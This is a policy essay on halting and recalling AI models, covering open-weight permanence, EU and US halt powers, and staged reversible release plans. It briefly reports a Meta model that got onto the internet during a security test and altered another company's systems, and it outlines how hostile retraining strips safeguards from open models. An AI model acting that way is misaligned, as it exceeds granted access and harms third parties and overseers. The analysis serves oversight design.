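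Meta's attempt had the advantages of the company's wealth, a restrictive licence, and a model that had been out for only days. NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, which cites press coverage of the leak, concludes that developers cannot rescind access to weights once people can share them by other means. The French company Mistral has used this deliberately, publishing Mixtral 8x7B by torrent.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes pictures from written descriptions, remained available after its publisher deleted it. The American company Runway published the model in October 2022, and people made thousands of derivatives, many of them for a particular drawing style. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the one for this model, and gave no public reason. Software that fetched the model from that page stopped working. The derivatives stayed online, and within days other users had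 put copies of the original on Hugging Face under a different name, so programmers only had to change an address to get their software working again.

Runway's deletion therefore inconvenienced people who were using the model openly, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it. A deletion for safety reasons would have left the same copies available. This matters especially for image models, because Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

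### Hosting platforms, clouds and hardware

Other companies can somewhat limit the use of a published model even when its developer cannot. A download site has the widest reach, because a few models account for much of the use. Removing a popular model's page would stop most casual users from getting the model there. The site could also use uploaders' labels to find derivatives, which for Qwen would mean more than 170,000 pages.

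Unlabelled models are harder to find. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to identify models that break their content rules, and that no one has organised enough computing power to test thousands of models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed. Removing them all from the site would still leave the copies on people's own machines.

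Cloud companies and gateways can stop serving a model within a day. This works best for large models, which most people use through a service. Lambert and Brand find that Qwen leads in downloads because of its small models, while DeepSeek, whose models are large, leads in use on the gateway OpenRouter. But a cloud company in any country can download the same weights and offer the service again. A customer can also rent bare machines and run a model without telling the cloud company which model it is.

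The cost of hardware limits who can run the largest models. The weights of a model with $N$ parameters, stored at $b$ bits each, take up

$$M=\frac{N\,b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

of memory, and a computer needs somewhat more than that to run the model at a useful speed. Compressing a model usually means storing its weights with fewer bits, at some cost in quality.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
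|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| Largest open-weight model of early 2026 to July | 2.78 trillion | 2,780 GB | 1,390 GB |

A good home computer can hold the compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B, which became popular on Hugging Face faster than any model before it. The largest model needs about seven times as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B, which ran on hardware costing about $200,000. A machine for the largest model might therefore cost $1.4 million, or half that if the model is compressed. That price would stop a hobbyist, but not a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group, and all of them can rent the hardware by the hour.

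Hardware controls cover only a small share of model downloads. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with over 100 billion parameters account for 1% of downloads and those with under a billion account for 83%. These controls still cover the models most likely to have dangerous skills, but they become less effective as compression improves and developers distil large models into small ones.

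### What to settle before publication

Because no one can control every copy of a model once its weights are published, the safety work has to be done before release. The UK AI Security Institute considers the two most important measures to be testing by people with full access to the weights and filtering the training data.

Developers usually test a model with its safeguards in place, but if they plan to publish its weights, it is more relevant to test what the model can do after someone removes those safeguards. OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It delayed the release and, under controlled conditions, trained the model to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The test was realistic, because hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared, according to Özcan and colleagues.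 They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable results. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

The test measures danger without reducing it. It can also underestimate the danger, because people outside the company will have years to try things that the testers didn't think of in a few weeks. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of extra training made models considerably better than their developers had advertised. A developer should therefore want a wide margin between the test result and the level it considers unacceptable.

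Filtering removes text about a dangerous subject from a model's training data, so the model never learns about it. In research by the institute, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences added after training at resisting harmful retraining, and it did not significantly reduce the model's general performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

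Filtering appears to work best on a whole field of science, and less well on narrow topics or habits such as rudeness. Researchers who tried one version of it on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The filtered model also answered questions about biological threats quite well when given a text that contained the answers, so filtering helps least against somebody who already has good sources. An agent that can search the web might find such texts itself.

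*Tamper-resistant training* tries to make a finished model hard to retrain for harm. Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile retraining. When other researchers have attacked such models, the best have lasted only several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), and many have failed within dozens. The institute says that people can undo current methods in minutes. Even a model that held out for thousands of steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars to retrain, by Casper and colleagues' estimate, though collecting suitable training examples could be harder. Tamper resistance of this quality may put off a casual user, but a decision to publish should not depend on it.

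Some developers also publish a separate filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone can switch it off, but the institute still recommends it because it prevents accidents and gives other companies something to build into their products. *Beyond the Binary* cites research on such accidents, in which well-meaning people weakened a model's safeguards through retraining that looked harmless, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

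The last measure is to host the model for a time before publishing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 for 11 days. The developer can watch how people use the model and can still withdraw it. But users of a hosted model cannot strip out its safeguards, so this period reveals little about the misuse that publication would allow. As a partial solution, Casper and colleagues suggest letting customers retrain the model on the developer's servers, with few restrictions on their training data, because the purpose is to learn what people would do with the weights. This seems sensible if the developer vets the customers, but reckless if it is open to the general public.

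A developer can also put some of the weights on users' machines and keep the rest on its server, but this slows the model down, and attackers can reconstruct the missing part if it is small. It could instead publish the weights in encrypted form, but present methods for running encrypted models handle tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as Qwen3.8-27B has.

### Does irrevocability count against publication?

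Many people who build with open-weight models think the models' permanence is an advantage. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in 2026, after reports that US officials might restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

The usual argument against blocking an open model rests on the NTIA's test of *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds. The agency compares the model with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with weights that are already public. If the model adds little danger by all three comparisons, the argument goes, blocking it protects nobody. On some tests, the leading open models are only two to five months behind closed ones, according to 凤凰网.

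The delay is much longer for some skills. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the open models scored below 10%. Publishing a model that matched Astra would make much more scientific skill publicly available, along with any misuse that skill makes possible.

Özcan and colleagues call existing models a moving target as a baseline. Small increases in danger can add up over many releases, just as small losses can add up over many updates to one model. Lonkar's remedy of using a fixed reference would work here too.

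Permanence also protects people from being cut off. Allied governments lost access to Mythos 5 in the June suspension, which could not have happened to a government with its own copy. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网.

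Buytaert would therefore let a government block publication only on clear evidence that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths, much easier than it already is, and that blocking it would reduce that danger rather than just move the release to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, although he expected one to. He would also regulate later steps, where a company decides what data and tools a model can access. He accepts that publication may be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control.

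That concession is the core of the opposing case. A developer that hosts a faulty model can correct its mistake, and one that has published the model cannot. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has a serious undiscovered flaw, which would do harm $h$ a month. If the developer could repair a hosted model within $T$ months, and published copies would go on adding harm for $L$ months, then publication adds an expected harm of

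$$\Delta = p\,h\,(L-T)$$

With a 2% chance of a flaw, 100 units of harm a month, a repair in one month and copies in use for two years, $\Delta$ is 46 units. If a rival is going to publish an equally dangerous model after four months anyway, the first developer's copies add harm for only those four months, and $\Delta$ falls to 6. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates the disagreement over open release fairly well. Supporters tend to assume that somebody else will publish soon, and critics reply that this happens because everyone reasons this way.

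Buytaert's standard of proof also has a practical flaw. If evidence of harm appears only after release, as the NTIA warns it may, a government that had to wait for it would almost never block a release. Testing a model with its safeguards removed is the best way to get evidence in time, and Buytaert already wants developers to be responsible for testing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly supports mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. People still disagree about what to do when a test is inconclusive. If the possible harm is mass death, it is better to wait, because a developer can publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are published.

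The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes in *Beyond the Binary* that a model's openness should depend on its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open, and no existing model would necessarily have to be withdrawn. Scientifically valuable models above a set danger threshold would be shared only with approved researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could study these models in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where they can run a model without holding its weights. Government AI safety institutes would write the tests and thresholds. The Centre accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

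A common threshold would solve the problem of rivals publishing anyway if they accepted it, but no government or international body has yet got them to do so. The tier for approved researchers is weaker than it looks. Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers, and its weights were on 4chan in about a week. Meta's checks were lighter than those for a medical database, so a stricter programme might hold for longer, but a leak by one careless or dishonest member would still make the release permanent. Of the restricted arrangements in the proposal, only the sandbox lets the developer withdraw the model.

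## Who can order a halt, and how far the order reaches

The European Union has given its regulator the legal power to take a model off the market. The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has no such law and used export rules instead in June 2026.

### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) distinguishes withdrawing an AI system from recalling it. A withdrawal aims to stop further supply of the system. A recall aims to get it back from the organisations that use it, or to disable it there. If a company sold a chatbot to airlines, withdrawing it would prevent new sales, while recalling it would switch it off at the airlines that had already bought it.

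These definitions cover AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the models inside them. Under a separate provision, *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission must evaluate a model and find serious grounds for concern before it requests milder safety measures, but Article 93 does not set this condition for withdrawal. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) nevertheless describes withdrawal as the last and most extreme step, after requests for documents and an evaluation.

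The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed many of the Act's other duties to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change Article 93 or its starting date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, PPC Land gives a later date, August 2027. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o, a 2024 model, well before then.

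*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out an emergency procedure under which the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that on first examination the provider seems to have broken the Act. The regulation sets no minimum waiting period for such an order, whereas a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

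The emergency procedure requires a breach of the rules, so danger alone is not enough. A developer that did all the required testing and still missed a serious fault may have broken no rule, and the Commission would then have to rely on Article 93.

A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that wanted to keep a model on sale might accept that risk. The 2026 amendment put stronger pressure on companies that build apps on their own models. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover when such a company ignores an order to correct a fault. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €5 million a day.

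How fast the Commission would act in practice is uncertain. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step. Christoph notes that the unit supervising the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation that the Commission employ at least 160 people on this work by 2030.

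An EU order applies only to the EU market, so a model withdrawn in France would remain available in Canada. It also has little effect on downloaded copies. The Act's definition of recall concerns systems supplied to *deployers*, a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as running a downloaded model at home. Because the Act defines a recall as a measure that "aims" at a result, a developer could arguably comply by deleting its download page and asking organisations to stop using their copies, even if the organisations did not.

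### What the United States used instead

The US Commerce Department halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of chips, software and other sensitive technology abroad. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of those controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warns that customers may have to comply too, because the controls also cover foreign nationals inside the United States. If a foreign employee uses internal company software that sends requests to a controlled model, the company itself may be exporting the model.

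Export controls are much weaker against copies of a model's weights. They can prohibit a developer from sending weights abroad, but they can't bring back weights that are already there.

Verik's *The Recall That Was Issued* (2026), an unsigned opinion essay, compares the June order with a car recall. The agency that recalls a car also has the expertise and procedures to judge whether it is unsafe, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but has no power to halt them. The essay goes too far when it describes export control as all-or-nothing, since two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 named organisations to use Mythos 5 again. But it is right in its main criticism that no law required the government to test Amazon's report before acting on it, publish its reasons, or give Anthropic a way to appeal.

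On 2 June, ten days before the halt, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models have strong enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this scheme as the basis for compulsory licensing. It gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme, until 1 August, a month after Fable 5 had come back.

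In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) considers the government's review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may fear export controls. He reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. The executive order contains no such exception, and the government has published little about how the review works.

If MacCarthy is right, the review leaves out the models that need it most, because the government cannot recall weights after they are published. MacCarthy's example is Meta, which disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and it would be odd to examine 1.1 but exempt 1.2.

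MacCarthy would ban open-weight models that fail a review, and enforce the ban through download sites and American cloud companies. He compares this with gun laws, which improve safety even though some criminals ignore them. The comparison is a fair answer to people who think a ban would achieve nothing, but it is weaker for the most dangerous misuse, because one person can copy a model, unlike a gun, for everyone else for free. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach servers abroad, and wants the United States to negotiate with China about them.

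### State laws and the bills in Congress

Three American states have laws that require information from developers of the most advanced models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These reports could alert officials to a dangerous model, but they would need another law to stop it.

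In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced the same week. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

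In June, Anthropic asked Congress for a law that would let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. The draft bill it circulated in October made such a block much harder to obtain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

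In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and will change.

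The word "imminent" is the draft's biggest weakness. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help a skilled group make a dangerous virus in a year. The harm is foreseeable, but a judge might well find that it isn't imminent. By the time it was, the weights would have been public for months and a court order would achieve very little. An imminence test is much more reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can still switch off when the danger gets closer. A better bill would drop the imminence requirement for decisions about publishing weights.

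Anthropic's wish for a strict test is understandable after the June order and its dispute with the Pentagon. The appeals court in that dispute left the weighing of risks to the defence secretary, which may be why the draft rules out deference. But the draft protects reckless developers as much as careful ones.

### The "full shutdown" clause of SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to ensure that it could promptly carry out a "full shutdown" and write down the conditions under which it would do so. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest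 models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model and its derivatives, but only where these were "controlled by a developer". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed an earlier version that open-source programmers had feared would make publishing weights illegal.

A law requiring a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model would in effect prohibit publishing the weights, because the developer would break the law as soon as someone else downloaded them. A hidden off switch in the files would not help, since whoever holds the files can remove it.

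If a law leaves out copies the developer doesn't control, as SB 1047 did, developers can still legally publish a model, but the duty to halt it covers less of its use with each download. A developer could escape most of that duty by publishing. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by also putting duties on download sites and cloud companies, but private copies will remain. A legislature must either accept that it can't stop those copies or forbid the publication that creates them.

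It can make that choice model by model. Another clause of SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model, openly or otherwise, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable mass deaths or similar harm. A shutdown duty for hosted models and a safety test before publication work well together.

The table compares the halt powers that exist with two proposals.

| Power | Trigger | Who must act | Speed | Copies already released | Users abroad |
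|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | Commission considers a halt necessary and appropriate | Provider | No fixed time | Recall is aimed at organisations, not private users | Keep access outside the EU |
| EU, emergency measure | Urgent risk and an apparent breach of the Act | Provider | No minimum wait | Remain; only supply stops | Keep access outside the EU |
| US export controls | National security | Developer, and customers who pass on access | Under five hours in June 2026 | Remain | Lose access, as do foreign nationals in the US |
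| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk, proved in court | Developer | As fast as the court | Remain | Depends on the court's order |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Conditions the developer wrote in advance | Developer | "Promptly" | Only those the developer controls | Lose access |

### Who should hold the power

A company, an independent board, a regulator and a court each have different strengths, which is a reason to divide the work among them.

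| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Minutes to hours | Sees the logs and can test the model | Waits too long, to protect its sales |
| Independent board | Hours to days | Depends on what the company shows it | Goes easy on a company that pays it |
| Regulator | Hours | Often second-hand, but can compare companies | Political pressure and false alarms |
| Court | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full ruling | Depends on the evidence each side brings | Acts too late if the standard of proof is high |

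The company should always be able to halt its own model, because nobody else can act as quickly on the information in the logs. But it shouldn't be the only one with that power, because it loses money during a halt and other people bear most of the harm if the halt is delayed.

An independent board is better at warning of a danger than at responding to it. Like the boards that monitor clinical trials, it can see confidential evidence without having a stake in the product. But its independence needs protection. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and the developer could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would also give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, nearly as long as Fable 5 was on sale before its suspension.

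That leaves the question of how much evidence a regulator should need. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $h$ the harm the model would do each day if it is, and $w$ the harm that each day of a halt does to users. A halt is worth continuing for another day when

$$p\,h > w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{w}{h}$$

Suppose $h$ is 100 units and $w$ is 5. The regulator should halt the model if the alarm is more than 5% likely to be real. An unchecked report with a 10% chance of being right would justify a halt on Friday night. If tests over the weekend reduce that chance to 2%, the regulator should lift the halt on Monday. A good law would therefore let officials act on weak evidence but require them to review the halt soon afterwards.

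One option is to let a regulator halt a model for 72 hours on its own authority, after which the halt would lapse unless a court extended it. The developer would see the evidence at the start, except for secret material, which the judge could read in private. For the June suspension of Fable 5, the 72 hours would have run out at about 5:20pm on Monday 15 June. To extend the halt, the government would have had to show a judge why Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals, and Anthropic could have presented its evidence that weaker models found the same flaws. Based on what is publicly known, the suspension would probably have ended more than two weeks earlier than it did.

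American federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and these normally last up to 14 days. A bigger risk than delay is that judges defer to officials whenever they mention national security. A statute could require judges to weigh the evidence for themselves, as Anthropic's draft does, and to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, which the draft omits. It should also forbid officials to issue a second 72-hour order on the same evidence, or they could renew a poorly supported order indefinitely.

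Verik also proposes that the law grade findings. A jailbreak that unlocks something other models already offer would call for a milder response than one that unlocks capabilities they lack. A capability above a catastrophic threshold, or a foreign adversary's access to the weights, would have its own procedure. This would help officials choose between a filter and a shutdown.

### Allies who can be "unplugged overnight"

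After the June order, Bruno Retailleau said that a dependent nation can be "unplugged overnight", a worry that several allied governments share. Just Security reports that governments from Canada to Europe were already trying to rely less on American technology, and that many people suspect US officials of favouring companies for personal or political reasons.

Governments also have unequal power to halt a model. If the European Commission withdraws an American model, Europeans lose access but Americans don't. If Washington orders an American developer to stop serving foreigners, every other country can lose the model at once, and their governments have no say.

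A clear American statute would address most of this objection. If the law set a published test based on how dangerous a model is, an ally could predict roughly when it might lose access and prepare a fallback. If a halt had to apply equally to American and foreign users, officials could not easily use it as a bargaining tool, because it would affect American voters and companies too. Published reasons and a right of appeal for foreign customers would make favouritism easier to spot.

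These protections would mean little if the president could still use export controls against the same model. Allies would therefore benefit from the clause in Anthropic's draft that bars every other agency from suspending a model, though safety advocates dislike it because it makes halts harder. A compromise would make the new statute the only way to halt a released model but give it a reasonable standard of proof.

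Allies would still have some reason to worry, because Congress can change a statute and an ally may have to accept a halt based on secret evidence it can't examine. In a real emergency, a halt would cut off a foreign hospital or cyber-defence agency however fair the procedure was. The United States could reduce that harm by agreeing in advance which allied institutions would keep access through vetted accounts, as its own institutions did with Mythos 5. Those exemptions would make sense when the danger is misuse by the public, but not when the model itself is out of control.

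## Designing stages of access that can be reversed

A model's developer largely decides how much a halt can achieve, even if someone else has the power to halt it, because the developer chooses who gets access and in what order. Staged access sometimes just means releasing a model slowly, but a stage makes a halt easier only if the developer can close it again, preferably without closing the others.

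*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* separates two older ideas that a reversible release has to combine. Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed, through hosted access, to fully open. Toby Shevlane proposed *structured access*, where a developer offers a model through an interface it controls so it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. A developer can move along Solaiman's gradient without any of Shevlane's controls, but then each stage only delays wider access.

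### Reversible steps first

The basic rule is to start with the stages where the developer can withdraw the largest share of access, and to leave anything irrevocable until the end. Developers learn most about a model's faults once many people use it, and they can act on that knowledge only while they still control nearly all of its use. The drawback is that people who need their own copy, such as researchers who study weights or a clinic without a reliable internet connection, have to wait longest.

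Every hosted stage has a withdrawable share close to 100%, so the rule does not rank them. A sensible way to order them is by how long withdrawal takes and how many other companies have to help. Direct access then comes before cloud resale, and private installations come after both. This order is awkward for large businesses that buy everything through a cloud company. Anthropic did not follow it with Mythos Preview, its first model with exceptional hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could reach the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own API. Cloud access added little risk with about 50 known organisations, but it would add much more with a million unknown customers.

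A private installation would be easier to withdraw if the model could run only on approved machines. This approach, called hardware locking, needs specialised secure hardware, and Casper and colleagues think it could help only in niche cases.

An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests publishing research papers and the general architecture first, then opening an API, and publishing the weights last. But a published paper, like published weights, cannot be recalled. A short description of the design reveals little, whereas a detailed recipe might help a rival rebuild the model, so the recipe belongs near the end.

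### Knowing who has access, and for how long

A developer can withdraw access from some users in a stage only if its records show which accounts are theirs. In June 2026 Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans and had to shut everyone out, but two weeks later it could readmit a list of named organisations. For each account, a developer should record the details a regulator or safety team is likely to sort by, such as the organisation, its country, the kind of work and which safeguards are off.

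Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals access with fewer blocked requests, works this way. Since October it has had three tiers. Defense Access covers ordinary protective work and is open to individuals. Red Team Access lets an organisation name up to 75 people who carry out authorised attacks, and Specialized Access covers up to 25 who test systems such as power grids. Larger customers switch access on by staff group, so they can also switch it off for one group. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit of named people loses access everywhere until it is back within the limit.

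Verification takes applicants' time and reduces their privacy. An individual needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires background checks, and Anthropic was taking longer than its two-week target to review applications. Some competent people will never have the required documents.

People who are not on a developer's list of approved partners may still get access to a restricted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. A developer therefore has to check that requests come from people on the list, for example by requiring physical security keys.

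Access should also lapse unless somebody renews it. A developer may forget an account or hesitate to cut off a paying customer, and with an expiry date, doing nothing closes the account instead of leaving it open. How much this helps depends on the term. Suppose approvals last $L$ days and their end dates fall evenly over that period. If the developer stops renewing them, the share still active after $t$ days is

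$$A(t)=1-\frac{t}{L}\qquad (t\le L)$$

If a developer stops renewing 90-day approvals whose expiry dates are evenly spread, 92% of accounts still work a week later, whereas none do if each account depends on a key that expires after seven days. A developer can combine the two by having staff review each approval every few months while its servers automatically issue new short-lived keys for as long as the approval is valid. Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and will stop accepting API keys altogether on 15 December 2026.

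Expiry locks out some people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI gave individual members of Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, until 1 October 2026 to meet new security requirements or lose their access. A member who repairs a faulty setup has to apply again, and OpenAI does not guarantee approval. A hospital whose access expires should get a fallback model instead of an error message.

### Fallbacks, integrators and saved answers

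Each stage needs an earlier model to return to, and enough servers to run that model for everyone who is moved back. If the old model handles 30% of traffic and the developer suddenly moves the other 70% back to it, the old model needs more than three times the capacity it was using. The developer can keep spare machines, which is expensive, or reload the new model's machines with the old one, which takes longer. A reasonable compromise is to keep enough spare capacity for emergency services and other critical users, and let everyone else wait while the machines reload.

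Integrators should agree to a maximum time for disabling the model in their products. The developer can refuse an integrator's key without permission, but it will hesitate if it expects thousands of products to fail. If the deadline has been tested, the developer knows when it can refuse the key without leaving anyone with a broken product. The limit must cover the whole chain of companies, so it should run from the developer's notice for every firm. If three firms each had four hours from hearing from the firm above, the last might not finish for 12 hours.

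Developers need to prepare the shutdown notice in advance. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) includes guidance on planning what to tell people when a system is switched off, such as the reasons, the workarounds and whom to contact. Small integrators may not have staff on call at night, and some will choose a supplier with looser requirements. Until integrators can meet a shutdown deadline, the developer can keep a restricted model out of their products. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or build it into anything for outside users. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service built on its program, and does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

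When a model is hosted, its answers are the only thing customers can keep permanently, so the developer should limit how many each customer can collect. With a limit of 500 answers a day, a verified company would need ten days to collect 5,000, as many as the Shanghai researchers took from o1, and 71 years to collect the 13 million that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. A cap therefore does little to stop a small, well-chosen collection, but it prevents a large one if the same people can't open thousands of accounts.

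Programming agents may need far more than 500 requests a day, and the developer will have to grant exceptions. Fable 5 has a more selective limit, under which Anthropic sends requests that look like distillation to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This makes bulk collection easier to spot, but businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing lose that protection.

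### Conditions written in advance

Before a stage opens, the developer should also write down which results will send the release back and which will allow it forward. Once the stage is open, the developer has customers, revenue and a launch date to defend, which can make almost any test result look acceptable.

Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 shows why this matters. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general access to such abilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to everyone and said the safeguards were robust enough. It had been working on them for months, and outside bug hunters had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, so the decision may have been sound. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress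 towards one in a short test, and Anthropic had not published what result would have been bad enough to postpone the release.

Written conditions can be wrong or abused. If any jailbreak sends a model back a stage, a competitor can force it back by publicising a trivial one. The condition should therefore depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, which is the first of the four criteria in Anthropic's proposed severity scale. A developer should also be free to move a model back for a reason nobody foresaw, but should move it forward only when the written conditions are met.

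### A worked plan

Suppose a developer wants to release Heron 2, an invented model that is very good at finding software flaws. Heron 1 stays in service as the fallback. Heron 2's weights remain on servers under contract until the last stage. The times are targets that the developer would have to confirm in drills.

| Stage | Who has access | How the developer withdraws it | Time | What is left |
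|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal use | 400 named employees | Cancels their permissions | 1 minute | Code and files that Heron 2 wrote |
| 2. Vetted partners | 40 organisations, up to 25 named people each | Cancels an organisation's keys, or one person's | 15 minutes | Partners' saved answers |
| 3. Limited API | 2,000 verified companies, for internal work only, 500 answers a day each | Refuses keys and sends requests to Heron 1 | 1 hour | Up to a million saved answers for each day the stage was open |
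| 4. General access | 20 million app users and any API customer, with filters on hacking requests | Moves critical users to Heron 1 first, then everyone else | 1 hour to stop, up to a day to restore everyone on Heron 1 | Saved answers, and people who relied on Heron 2 |
| 5. Cloud resale | Customers of two cloud companies | Cloud companies close it in every region and the developer sends test requests | 4 hours | The same, among customers the developer may be unable to identify or warn |
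| 6. Published weights | Anyone | Deletes the download page and closes the hosted versions | Hours for the hosted versions, never for copies | Every copy and derivative |

The stages are cumulative, so the partners and the verified companies keep their accounts when Heron 2 reaches general access, and the developer can close stage 4 without closing stages 2 and 3. The withdrawable share stays near 100% through stage 5, as long as nobody steals the weights. If downloaded copies account for 10% of use in the first month after publication and 30% within a year, the share falls to 90% and then to 70%.

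| Move | Go ahead only if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | Cancelling permissions stops every internal job in a surprise drill | A job keeps running, or an employee finds Heron 2 acting outside its instructions |
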